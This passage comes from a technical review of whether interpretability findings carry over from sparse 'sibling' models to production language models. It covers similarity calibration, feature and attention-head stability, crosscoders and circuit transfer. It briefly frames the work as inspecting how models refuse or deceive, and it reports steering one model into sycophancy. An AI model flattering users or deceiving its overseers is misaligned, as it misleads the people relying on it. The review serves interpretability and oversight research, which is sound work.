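With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 texts, the chance level is 4,096 / (4,096 + 1,024), or 0.8. Two unrelated models get a high score because each text resembles itself in both models. Reducing the chance level to 0.1 would take about 37,000 texts. For mKNN, the chance level with n texts is k / (n − 1), whatever the width. With k = 10 and 1,024 texts, that is about 0.01.

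Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This makes a model effectively narrower than its number of units suggests, so the chance level of CKA is usually lower than the formula gives. Researchers therefore have to measure the chance level for each pair of models.

The number of layers matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and even if every score were due to chance, the highest would be above the average.

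Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with a permutation test.

1. Calculate the similarity score in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the texts in one model, so that its activations on one text are paired with the other model's activations on a different text. Calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on artificial data.
4. Find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
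5. Rescale the original score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

If τ is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. When researchers report the highest score over many pairs of layers, they have to apply each shuffle to all layers of the model and record the highest resulting score. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best would still inflate the result.

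Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and vision models with 204 pairs. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after, while mKNN's stayed at about 0.85. The distances between neighbouring inputs did not match across models. They conclude that the convergence in overall geometry largely disappears after calibration, but similarity in which inputs are neighbours remains. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things.

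### Coarse and fine agreement

Agreement on neighbours may be weak evidence that two models are alike when the collection of pictures is small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 10 nearest of 1,024 pictures are often not very similar to the original, because the collection contains nothing closer. Two models can then agree just because both put cars near other vehicles. With millions of pictures, they may choose different neighbours, because a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

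When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for one pair of language and vision models. That is still thousands of times the level expected by chance, so the models do share something. But the agreement remained stable only when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size, which tests for agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is similarly coarse. They also tested 55 language models and, when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, found that recent models did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

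The results are more encouraging for siblings, because a sibling and its production model take the same kind of data as input. On the same enlarged collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept mKNN scores of 0.35 to 0.62. These pairs included two OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters. However, these were ordinary models, and a sparsity constraint could reduce the agreement.

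Koepke and colleagues also show that CKA can hide disagreement about detail. They compared language and vision models on a large set of labelled photographs and detailed captions. CKA between the two kinds of model reached 83–92% of its level between vision models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here compares how two models rank all pairs of inputs by distance, reached only 51–58%. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, and agreement by RSA was highest when they kept only those three. CKA will probably miss a rare tendency that a developer wants to know about, just as translation error at a bridge does.

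### What 16 language models have in common

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the results are averages over all 91 pairs of 14 of the models.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They call this difference the generation gap, and conclude that models encode questions in similar ways but produce answers in different ways. If they are right, a sibling's circuits for reading text will be a better guide to the production model than its circuits for choosing what to write. This would be a serious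 limitation, because decisions to refuse or deceive are choices about what to write.

Networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 versus 0.612). The models were also more alike on hard questions (those that at most 4 of the 14 models answered correctly) than on easy ones (those that at least 10 answered correctly).

Usama and Chang do not give a chance level for each of these scores. Mistral 7B, one of their models, has a width of 4,096, so the noise formula gives a rough idea of how large the problem could be.

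| Comparison | Questions | Reported CKA | CKA of pure noise at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 201 | 0.897 | 0.95 |
| Easy questions | 224 | 0.830 | 0.95 |
| Before the decision | 800 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| After the decision | 800 | 0.274 | 0.84 |
| Random networks | 800 | 0.864 | 0.84 |
| Trained networks | 800 | 0.612 | 0.84 |

Several reported scores are below the level for noise, which confirms that real activations are not spread evenly over all directions. The true chance levels are therefore lower than those in the table, but the raw scores don't show how much lower. A CKA of 0.897 on 201 questions is weak evidence that the models have much in common.

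The difference between hard and easy questions has better support. The reported difference is 0.067, and the slight difference in size between the two groups would change the chance level by only about 0.005. The models also shared more neighbours on hard questions (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and the chance level for that measure is at most 0.05. But the result varied by subject. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and for everyday situations the difference was only 0.007. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics reversed because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

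Width alone can't explain the generation gap, because each model has the same width before and after the decision. But if activations spread over many directions in the earlier layers and only a few in the later ones, chance would raise the earlier layers' score more. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Where to divide the layers is also uncertain, since a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct doesn't show when that answer was determined. The gap is a reason to test early and late layers separately, but a developer shouldn't rely on its size until someone repeats the measurement with calibrated scores.

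The random networks also shared more neighbours than trained networks did (0.592 compared with 0.435), so they really were alike. As with the random copies of BERT, much of the structure of the text probably survives the random layers. A permutation test doesn't remove this kind of similarity, because shuffling the texts also breaks the connection between the two random networks, and their resemblance therefore counts as greater than chance. To find out how much of a similarity score comes from training, a developer also has to measure untrained networks.

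Usama and Chang next asked whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right about another's 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal was weak. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. This test was limited because all 14 models agreed on the correct answer to only five questions. In a larger test, 5.5% of answers changed.

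They conclude that the models represent whether they are likely to be correct but make little use of this information. But the probe was barely better than guessing, so it may have missed the directions that matter. Either way, a developer can't assume information affects a model's answers just because a probe can find it in two models.

### Why equal outputs do not imply equal internals

A close match in behaviour is no guarantee of similar internals either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to produce hidden activations, and the second multiplies those by W₂ to produce the output. Take any matrix Q that has an inverse, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same:

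W₂Q⁻¹ × QW₁x = W₂W₁x

However, the hidden activations are now multiplied by Q. For instance, Q might make one hidden unit's activation ten times as large, and the second layer would then divide it by ten. No test of the outputs could detect the change, but CKA could fall considerably.

Braun and colleagues also showed this in a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They altered its hidden activations on 1,024 images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden activations but produce different outputs from them.

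These networks show what is possible, but ordinary training doesn't produce networks like them. For the linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that a network can perform well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs without adopting a representation that reflects its task. But it must adopt one to tolerate small random changes to its weights. Networks with this tolerance have small readout weights and hidden activations, and ordinary training may favour such solutions. A sparsity constraint favours different properties, so a sibling trained on the same data could reach a different solution.

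More can be proved about a language model's last layer. The model gives each possible next token y a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final activations f(x) by a list of numbers g(y) for that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum is over all possible tokens y′. If two models have last layers of equal width and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final activations must be the same up to a reversible linear map, provided that the activations and token lists span the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if the probabilities are only close, meaning that their KL divergence is small, the activations need not be even approximately the same up to such a map.

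Two models can give almost the same outputs but represent their inputs differently. Suppose one model gives a picture a 99.9% chance of showing a dog, 0.09% a cat and 0.01% a spaceship, and another swaps the cat and spaceship figures. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.002, because both are nearly certain the picture shows a dog. But the first model represents the picture as more like a cat than a spaceship, and the second does the opposite. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the similarity of their final activations, measured by CCA, stayed near zero. They also trained the same image classifier twice and got almost equal losses, 1.19 and 1.18. One version represented pictures of trucks between those of cars and ships, and the other between those of cars and horses.

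Developers usually train one model to imitate another by reducing KL divergence, but a tied sibling trained this way may still differ from its target inside. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that matching the logits themselves limits how different the final activations can be. KL divergence guarantees a limit on the distance between logits only if no probability is below some minimum τ, and even then the bound on the squared distance is the divergence multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

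They tested the difference on pictures of birds labelled with attributes such as crest colour. Students trained with KL divergence identified the birds as well as their teacher did, but a linear classifier recovered the attributes from their activations only slightly better than chance. For students trained to match logits, the classifier came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy in the best case. The models were small and the theory covers only the last layer, but a developer who ties a sibling to a frontier model through its outputs has good reason to match logits. Gao and colleagues' bridges also match activations at every layer, which is a more direct constraint.

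*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical argument for expecting models to have similar internals. The argument applies to networks that solve a hard task with no redundant units. If the last layers of two such networks match up to a linear map, their individual units in earlier layers must also match, except in rare cases.

The argument depends on the nonlinear step that each unit applies. ReLU, for example, produces a kink where a unit's input crosses zero, and a linear map in the next layer can't remove it. If two networks have kinks in different places, and those kinks are necessary for the task, their outputs will differ. Yamins and Nayebi work backwards from the output to show that each layer has to match. In transformers, this applies to units inside the attention and MLP blocks, while the residual stream has to match only up to a linear map.

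Large language models probably have many redundant units, so they may not meet the main condition. Sparse siblings often have many more neurons than a dense model of equal ability, so not every neuron can be paired with a separate one in the dense model. Yamins and Nayebi also note that duplicating or rescaling units can change CKA and RSA even when two networks use the same features, so a low score may not mean that the features differ.

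### Comparing a sibling with its production model

Since theory doesn't settle how alike a given pair will be, a developer has to measure it. The following procedure avoids the main errors.

1. **Choose the inputs for the question.** To learn about refusals, the developer should use requests that the production model refuses, each paired with a harmless request in similar words. In a broad mixture of texts, both models will separate recipes from computer code, and this will dominate the score. There should be many more texts than the model's width if CKA is to be informative. The developer should also choose the layers and several values of k before seeing any results, and report mKNN for each k, because a match on the nearest 1% of texts may not extend to finer distinctions.

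2. **Calibrate every score.** If the developer reports the best match among many layers, the permutation test has to include that choice. Gröger and colleagues warn that the basic test assumes independent samples. When many prompts come from the same template, the shuffling has to respect these groups. Shuffling texts only within a subject also makes the test more demanding, since the models then have to agree on more than the subject to beat the shuffled scores.

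3. **Compare with other seeds and with untrained networks.** Two dense models that differ only in their seed show how much similarity to expect without any sparsity constraint. Random networks show how much comes from the architecture and the text. Suppose random networks score 0.30, two dense seeds score 0.70, and the sibling and a dense model score 0.50. The sibling is then halfway between the two reference points, which 0.50 alone would not reveal. Few developers could afford to train a frontier model again for this purpose, but they can train several smaller models of the same architecture. They should then state that the upper reference point comes from a smaller scale.

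4. **Add a causal test.** Suppose both models separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a similar way. The developer can use a map between their activations to find the production model's version of the sibling's signal, remove it, and check whether refusals become less common. Removing a random direction of the same size provides a control. If refusals fall only when the developer removes the matched signal, the production model relies on it. If they don't fall, the model may have a second mechanism that takes over, or it may represent the distinction without using it to decide. In that case the similarity score doesn't support a claim about how the production model refuses.

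## Testing whether concepts and circuits carry over

A similarity score describes a whole layer, but researchers who study a sibling usually want to know about one concept or circuit. If they find a unit in the sibling that tracks which kind of quotation mark opened a string, they can ask three questions about the production model.

1. Is the concept present? That is, can someone work out the kind of quotation mark from the production model's activations?
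2. Does a corresponding unit or direction store it? The production model might instead spread the information over many units that also do other jobs.
3. Does the same circuit use it? In the sibling, an attention head copies the signal from the opening mark to the end of the string. The production model might get the right answer in another way.

Two models can contain the same concept, and even store it similarly, without using it in the same way. The random copies of BERT contained information about whether a film review was positive, though they had never learned to use it. The production model could also have a clear direction for the kind of quotation mark but use it only to recognise dialogue in fiction, and close strings by other means. Most of the evidence so far is about whether concepts are present and how models store them, because showing that two models use a concept in the same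 way requires experiments on both.

### Matching features one to one

To compare two lists of features, researchers need a rule for deciding when two features are the same. The usual rule relies on cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the directions of two features in the space of activations.

Pairing each feature with its closest neighbour can give several features the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm gives each feature its own partner, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

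Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this method to compare SAEs trained on the same model, with the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in another SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B, the best match among 131,000 random directions would typically reach only about 0.07.

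Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them when trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, and two with 131,000 features each shared only 30% on a layer of Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature assigned as its match responded to fragments of longer words.

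Small dictionaries are much more stable. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs with only 15 features on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They averaged the activations over each sentence, so the features describe broad kinds of reasoning step. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched under the same 0.7 threshold, though this test did not also require a feature's encoder and decoder to match the same partner. A dictionary of 15 features only needs to capture the broadest divisions in the data, whereas one with 131,000 can divide the same material in many ways. Broad concepts should therefore match more often than narrow ones, some of which matter for safety.

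### Why two dictionaries of one model disagree

Each of these tests compared SAEs of a single model, so the disagreement between them came from the tool. One cause is that several sets of features can describe the same representation equally well. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. One SAE might describe the circle with features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is then 60° from the nearest feature in the other SAE, so no cosine similarity exceeds 0.5 and none of the features match, even though both SAEs describe the same circle.

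In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that rarely recurred often responded to word fragments or punctuation, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run.

Removing unstable features also changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, at least on average over ordinary text. This was true even though the team removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often. The team then pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. These reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries. A developer could build such dictionaries for each model before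 comparing the models.

Too little training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched when the smaller sample had 5 million tokens, and 29% when it had 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the large SAE's at 5 million, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately before its features have stabilized. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two such SAEs converge as the data grows, under several conditions. One is that the best dictionary is unique, which is not true of the circle above.

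A match rate between two models therefore means little without the rate for two dictionaries of the same model. Suppose two dictionaries of the production model share 30% of their features, and a dictionary of the sibling shares 24% with either of them. The cross-model rate is then four fifths of the same-model rate, even though 24% looks low on its own.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted from this correlation the best one found after randomly mixing the neurons in the other copy's layer. The mixed layer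 holds the same information, but its units no longer have any special meaning. This method comes from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues.

Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons had a counterpart by this test, which required a correlation at least 0.5 above the baseline. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4%. At all three thresholds, then, most neurons in GPT-2 Small have no close counterpart in another run. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main job, since two runs could divide the same work differently. For example, one run might have a single neuron for all months, while the other has separate neurons for summer and winter.

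Nandan and colleagues also report that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean the model barely needs about 94% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, and someone should repeat the experiment before a developer relies on the result.

### Features in different architectures

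Researchers can compare features from two different models by checking which tokens they fire on. One measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Cosine similarity can't compare the features directly, because each model has its own activation space.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) applied this measure to Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a fixed-size summary of the text that it carries from token to token. On 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, 99.98% of Mamba's SAE features had a Pythia counterpart with a similarity above 0.35. The few exceptions included features that mark the ends of documents, which may help Mamba reset its summary.

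A threshold of 0.35 is lenient. If two features each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 520 of them, their similarity is 520 / 1,480, or just over 0.35. They count as a match even though each fires on 480 tokens where the other does not.

Another comparison of Mamba with transformers was much less encouraging. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between their circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and found that just 5% of features were transferable. The paper concludes that features which look alike often encode different information. The two studies used different measures, so both could be right. The models may have features that fire on similar text but use them differently.

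A crosscoder connects two models more directly. It is an SAE trained on both models at once. It represents their activations on the same text with a single list of features and reconstructs each model's activations from that list. Every shared feature has one direction in each model, so researchers can use the list to translate between the models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies.

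To test the translation, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic (overly flattering and agreeable), which they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the shared features closest to this direction in Llama and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, weighting closer matches more heavily. When they added the result to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. This is good evidence that, at a scale of 8 billion parameters, a broad concept can have a usable counterpart in another architecture. It doesn't show that the two models become sycophantic through the same circuit without steering.

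An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error more than a feature that helps reconstruct only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for features of a single model. They found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. On artificial data with known answers, reserving space found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but also wrongly identified more concepts as exclusive.

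The number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are, because the researchers choose how much space to reserve for them. A developer could still use this method to look for features found only in the production model, which may represent concepts that studying the sibling couldn't reveal.

### Attention heads across training runs

The sibling circuits described so far depend on attention heads to move information between tokens, so it matters whether similar heads form each time a model is trained. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using 26 model designs with 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained each 2-, 4- or 8-layer design 50 times and each 12-layer design 5 times, changing only the random seed.

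1. On each of 100 prompts, record how much weight the head gives to every earlier token from every position.
2. Compare this pattern with those of all heads in the same layer of another copy, using cosine similarity. Average over the prompts and keep the best match.
3. Average the best matches over all the other copies.

Heads in the middle layers varied most. In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth, which is a bad sign for much deeper production models. Scores also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

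These scores need careful interpretation. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above zero, and two heads that both attend mainly to the first token will score close to 1. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the middle layers were the least similar to others in their own layer. Part of the dip may therefore arise because the early and late layers contain many similar heads, any of which would match well.

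The unstable heads may be important. In later layers, removing an unstable head tended to do more harm than removing other heads in the same layer, although this trend was small and noisy. The residual stream was more stable than the heads when measured with CKA, but the two stability scores are on different scales.

In the 8- and 12-layer models, heads were much more stable when trained with the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, than with the older Adam. The choice had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. A developer should therefore use the same optimiser for the sibling as for the production model.

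### One task, different heads

Researchers have to remove heads as well as compare their attention patterns, because heads with similar patterns may do different jobs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories, some of which contained a code word that the model later had to recall. All six copies learned the task, but Xu's method picked out a different set of heads in each.

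In one copy, four heads in the first layer attended back to the code word. Removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads in that layer had no effect. In a second copy, the method picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

Xu also removed the second copy's first-layer heads with the same numbers as those in the first copy's circuit, and accuracy fell to 25%. Xu concludes that both copies use these heads. However, the random control for the second copy removed heads only from the last two layers, so perhaps removing any four first-layer heads would have done as much damage. There is also no obvious reason for head 3 to have the same role in two models with different random starting weights.

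The evidence is better for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model with this ability predicts "B". The circuit has two steps. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "B" carries information about "A". When "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the position that carries this information and copies the token there, "B".

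Xu found this arrangement in three models with about a billion active parameters, trained by different groups or on different data. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total.

| Model | Induction heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
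| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Baseline accuracy was low because the test used sequences of random tokens. The control is weak for OLMoE, because removing random heads also lowered accuracy considerably. Removing the previous-token heads instead cut accuracy to 0.30% or less in all three models, as the two-step account predicts.

The circuits still differed in detail. OLMo's relied almost entirely on two heads, while Xu had to remove 11 from Pythia to bring accuracy to zero, and the heads were in different layers. A researcher who knew the circuit from one model would know what to look for in another, but not where to find it or how many heads to expect.

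### Code concepts in two larger models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) draws a similar distinction between what code models learn and where they represent it. In *CSP-Atlas* (2026), Piotr Wilam had mapped Python concepts in an eight-layer sparse model released by OpenAI. The later study applies the same method to two dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts.

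1. For a concept such as the "for" loop, write many prompts that contain it and vary everything else.
2. In each layer, keep the MLP outputs whose size exceeds a threshold on all of these prompts. Wilam calls these outputs neurons.
3. Repeat this with prompts in which the word "for" appears outside a loop, for instance in a comment.
4. Calculate the concept fraction, which is the share of neurons from step 2 that are missing from step 3. If 200 neurons respond to every loop and 150 of them also respond to the bare word, the fraction is 50 / 200, or 0.25.

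| Measurement | Qwen | DeepSeek | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of concepts by concept fraction | Correlation with DeepSeek: 0.64 for Python, 0.67 for Rust | Same | Recurs |
| Average concept fraction in Rust relative to Python | 2.9 times | 2.1 times | Recurs |
| Equivalent constructs that share neurons between the two languages | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Recurs |
| Average share of neurons in common for these constructs | 0.20 | 0.39 | Changes |
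| Layers with the clearest concept signal | 17–19 | 6–7 | Changes |
| Growth of circuits for six simple Python statements | Sharp rise in layers 2–3 | Gradual rise from layers 10–12 | Changes |
| Tight cluster of Rust keywords for types and traits | Found | Not found | Changes |

Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own neurons, while models differ in where and how they process those concepts. A test that works on layer 18 of Qwen would therefore target the wrong place in DeepSeek.

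The agreement about concepts may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Wilam finds that the concept fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the programming language, so two models that process the same keywords could produce similar rankings without having similar circuits. Running the same prompts through an untrained network would show how much of the correlation comes from the text.

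The causal evidence covers only Qwen and Python. Removing the neurons specific to a concept had the expected effect for "import", "try", "while" and "assert". The effect was marginal for function definitions and "for" loops, and for "break", removing random neurons had a larger effect. Wilam also trained probes that distinguished a concept from its bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer, even for concepts with so few specific neurons that removing them had no measurable effect. So a concept can be present even when the method finds no neurons that the model depends on for it.

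The method was also less clear-cut on dense models than on the sparse one. Many MLP outputs in the sparse model are exactly zero, so its active neurons are easy to identify. Dense models have few exact zeros, so the results depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. At 0.001, almost every neuron counted as part of every circuit, and at 0.1, almost none were specific to a concept. Wilam used 0.5, where some structure appeared.

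One finding from the sparse model did recur in both dense models. Within each model, the circuits for six simple statements with no nested code, including "import", "break" and "pass", changed in size from layer to layer in a similar way, although the pattern of growth differed between the three models. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

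### When different circuits are the same algorithm

Whether a circuit has carried over also depends on how abstractly researchers describe it. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks can learn to do this on larger clocks with p hours, where p is often a prime such as 113.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one small transformer did it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network turns each number a into an angle θ_a = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then adds the angles with standard formulas such as

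cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and scores each possible answer c by cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that some networks seemed to do something else. These networks take the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

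The part in the last brackets contains the sum, but the factor in front of it depends on the difference between the numbers. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the sum. A network can get around this by using several values of k, because numbers that are opposite for one value usually aren't for another. The Clock algorithm doesn't have this problem, so the two algorithms should produce different patterns of confidence. Zhong and colleagues called the midpoint algorithm the Pizza algorithm and found that small changes to the architecture or the training settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

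*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets Clock and Pizza networks as two versions of one approximate algorithm. For any one value of k, a network gives high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. Combining several values leaves only the answer that belongs to every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 4, must be 11.

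Both descriptions are useful, but they support different claims about a sibling. A Pizza sibling is a good guide to a Clock model if a developer only wants to know that the production model combines several partial answers, but a poor guide to which sums the model will answer with the least confidence. The claim therefore has to include the level of description, and the developer should fix that level before comparing the models, because almost any two circuits for a task will look the same at some level.

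### Ranking the evidence for transfer

The table ranks the findings within each kind of comparison. Experiments that remove or edit parts of a model count most, because they test whether the model uses what researchers have found. A mixture-of-experts model is treated as dense here because almost all its weights are nonzero.

| Strength of evidence | Across seeds | Across dense architectures | From sparse to dense |
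|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | A few heads carry code-word recall in each copy tested by removal (51 million parameters) | Two-step induction circuit (about 1 billion active); sycophancy direction (8 billion) | Two hand-picked edits through bridges (four layers) |
| Intermediate | Broad SAE features (7 billion); attention patterns in early layers (up to 124 million) | Which code concepts get their own neurons (about 7 billion) | Shared failure on long lists; group of six Python statements |
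| Weakest | Narrow SAE features; most single neurons | Features that fire on similar text in Mamba and Pythia | Same tokens hard to predict |
| Did not carry over | Exact heads, especially in middle layers | Layer positions; how circuits grow from layer to layer | Too few tests to say |

There is by far the least evidence that concepts and circuits carry over from sparse to dense models, and the case for siblings depends most on this evidence. The bridge edits used a sibling trained to match the dense model, and both models' failure on long lists is only a match in behaviour.

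The broadest result is that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, which Gao and colleagues offer only as preliminary evidence. Some tokens are hard for any model, so a stricter test would first subtract each token's loss under a very simple model, such as one that uses only the previous two tokens. If the remaining losses were still high and low on the same tokens in both the sparse and dense models, the text alone would be a less likely explanation.

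Induction may be a good place to look for a shared circuit. One of Gao and colleagues' sparse models seems to use two attention heads to track whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. The first head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, the second head attends to that copy and retrieves the type. Xu found the same two-step lookup in the dense models, where previous-token heads prepare the information and induction heads retrieve it.

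The resemblance is only between two descriptions, and the tasks differ. Researchers could test it by giving the variable task to a dense model that was never tied to the sparse one and removing the heads that copy names forward. If the account is right, the dense model should no longer be able to identify the variable's type, and restoring only the copied name should bring that ability back.

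## Testing whether training dynamics carry over

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. Researchers can run each of these copies, called checkpoints, as a model in its own right. A sibling's checkpoints could show the order in which abilities appear and whether they appear gradually or suddenly, which comparing two finished models can't show.

Interpretable siblings could also help trace a behaviour to the data that caused it. Suppose a sibling starts answering English prompts in Russian between two checkpoints. Researchers can resume training from the earlier checkpoint, with and without the suspect examples, and see whether the behaviour still appears. Repeating this for every suspect example would take a great deal of compute with a frontier model, but is practical with a small sibling. The results are useful only if the production model responds to its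 data in a similar way.

The production model's own checkpoints may also let researchers compare it with a sibling of similar ability. The finished model is far more capable than any sibling, but one of its early checkpoints may be about equally capable.

### Choosing a common clock

To compare two training runs, researchers must decide which checkpoints correspond. They can match checkpoints by training step, tokens seen or loss, and these methods can produce different pairs.

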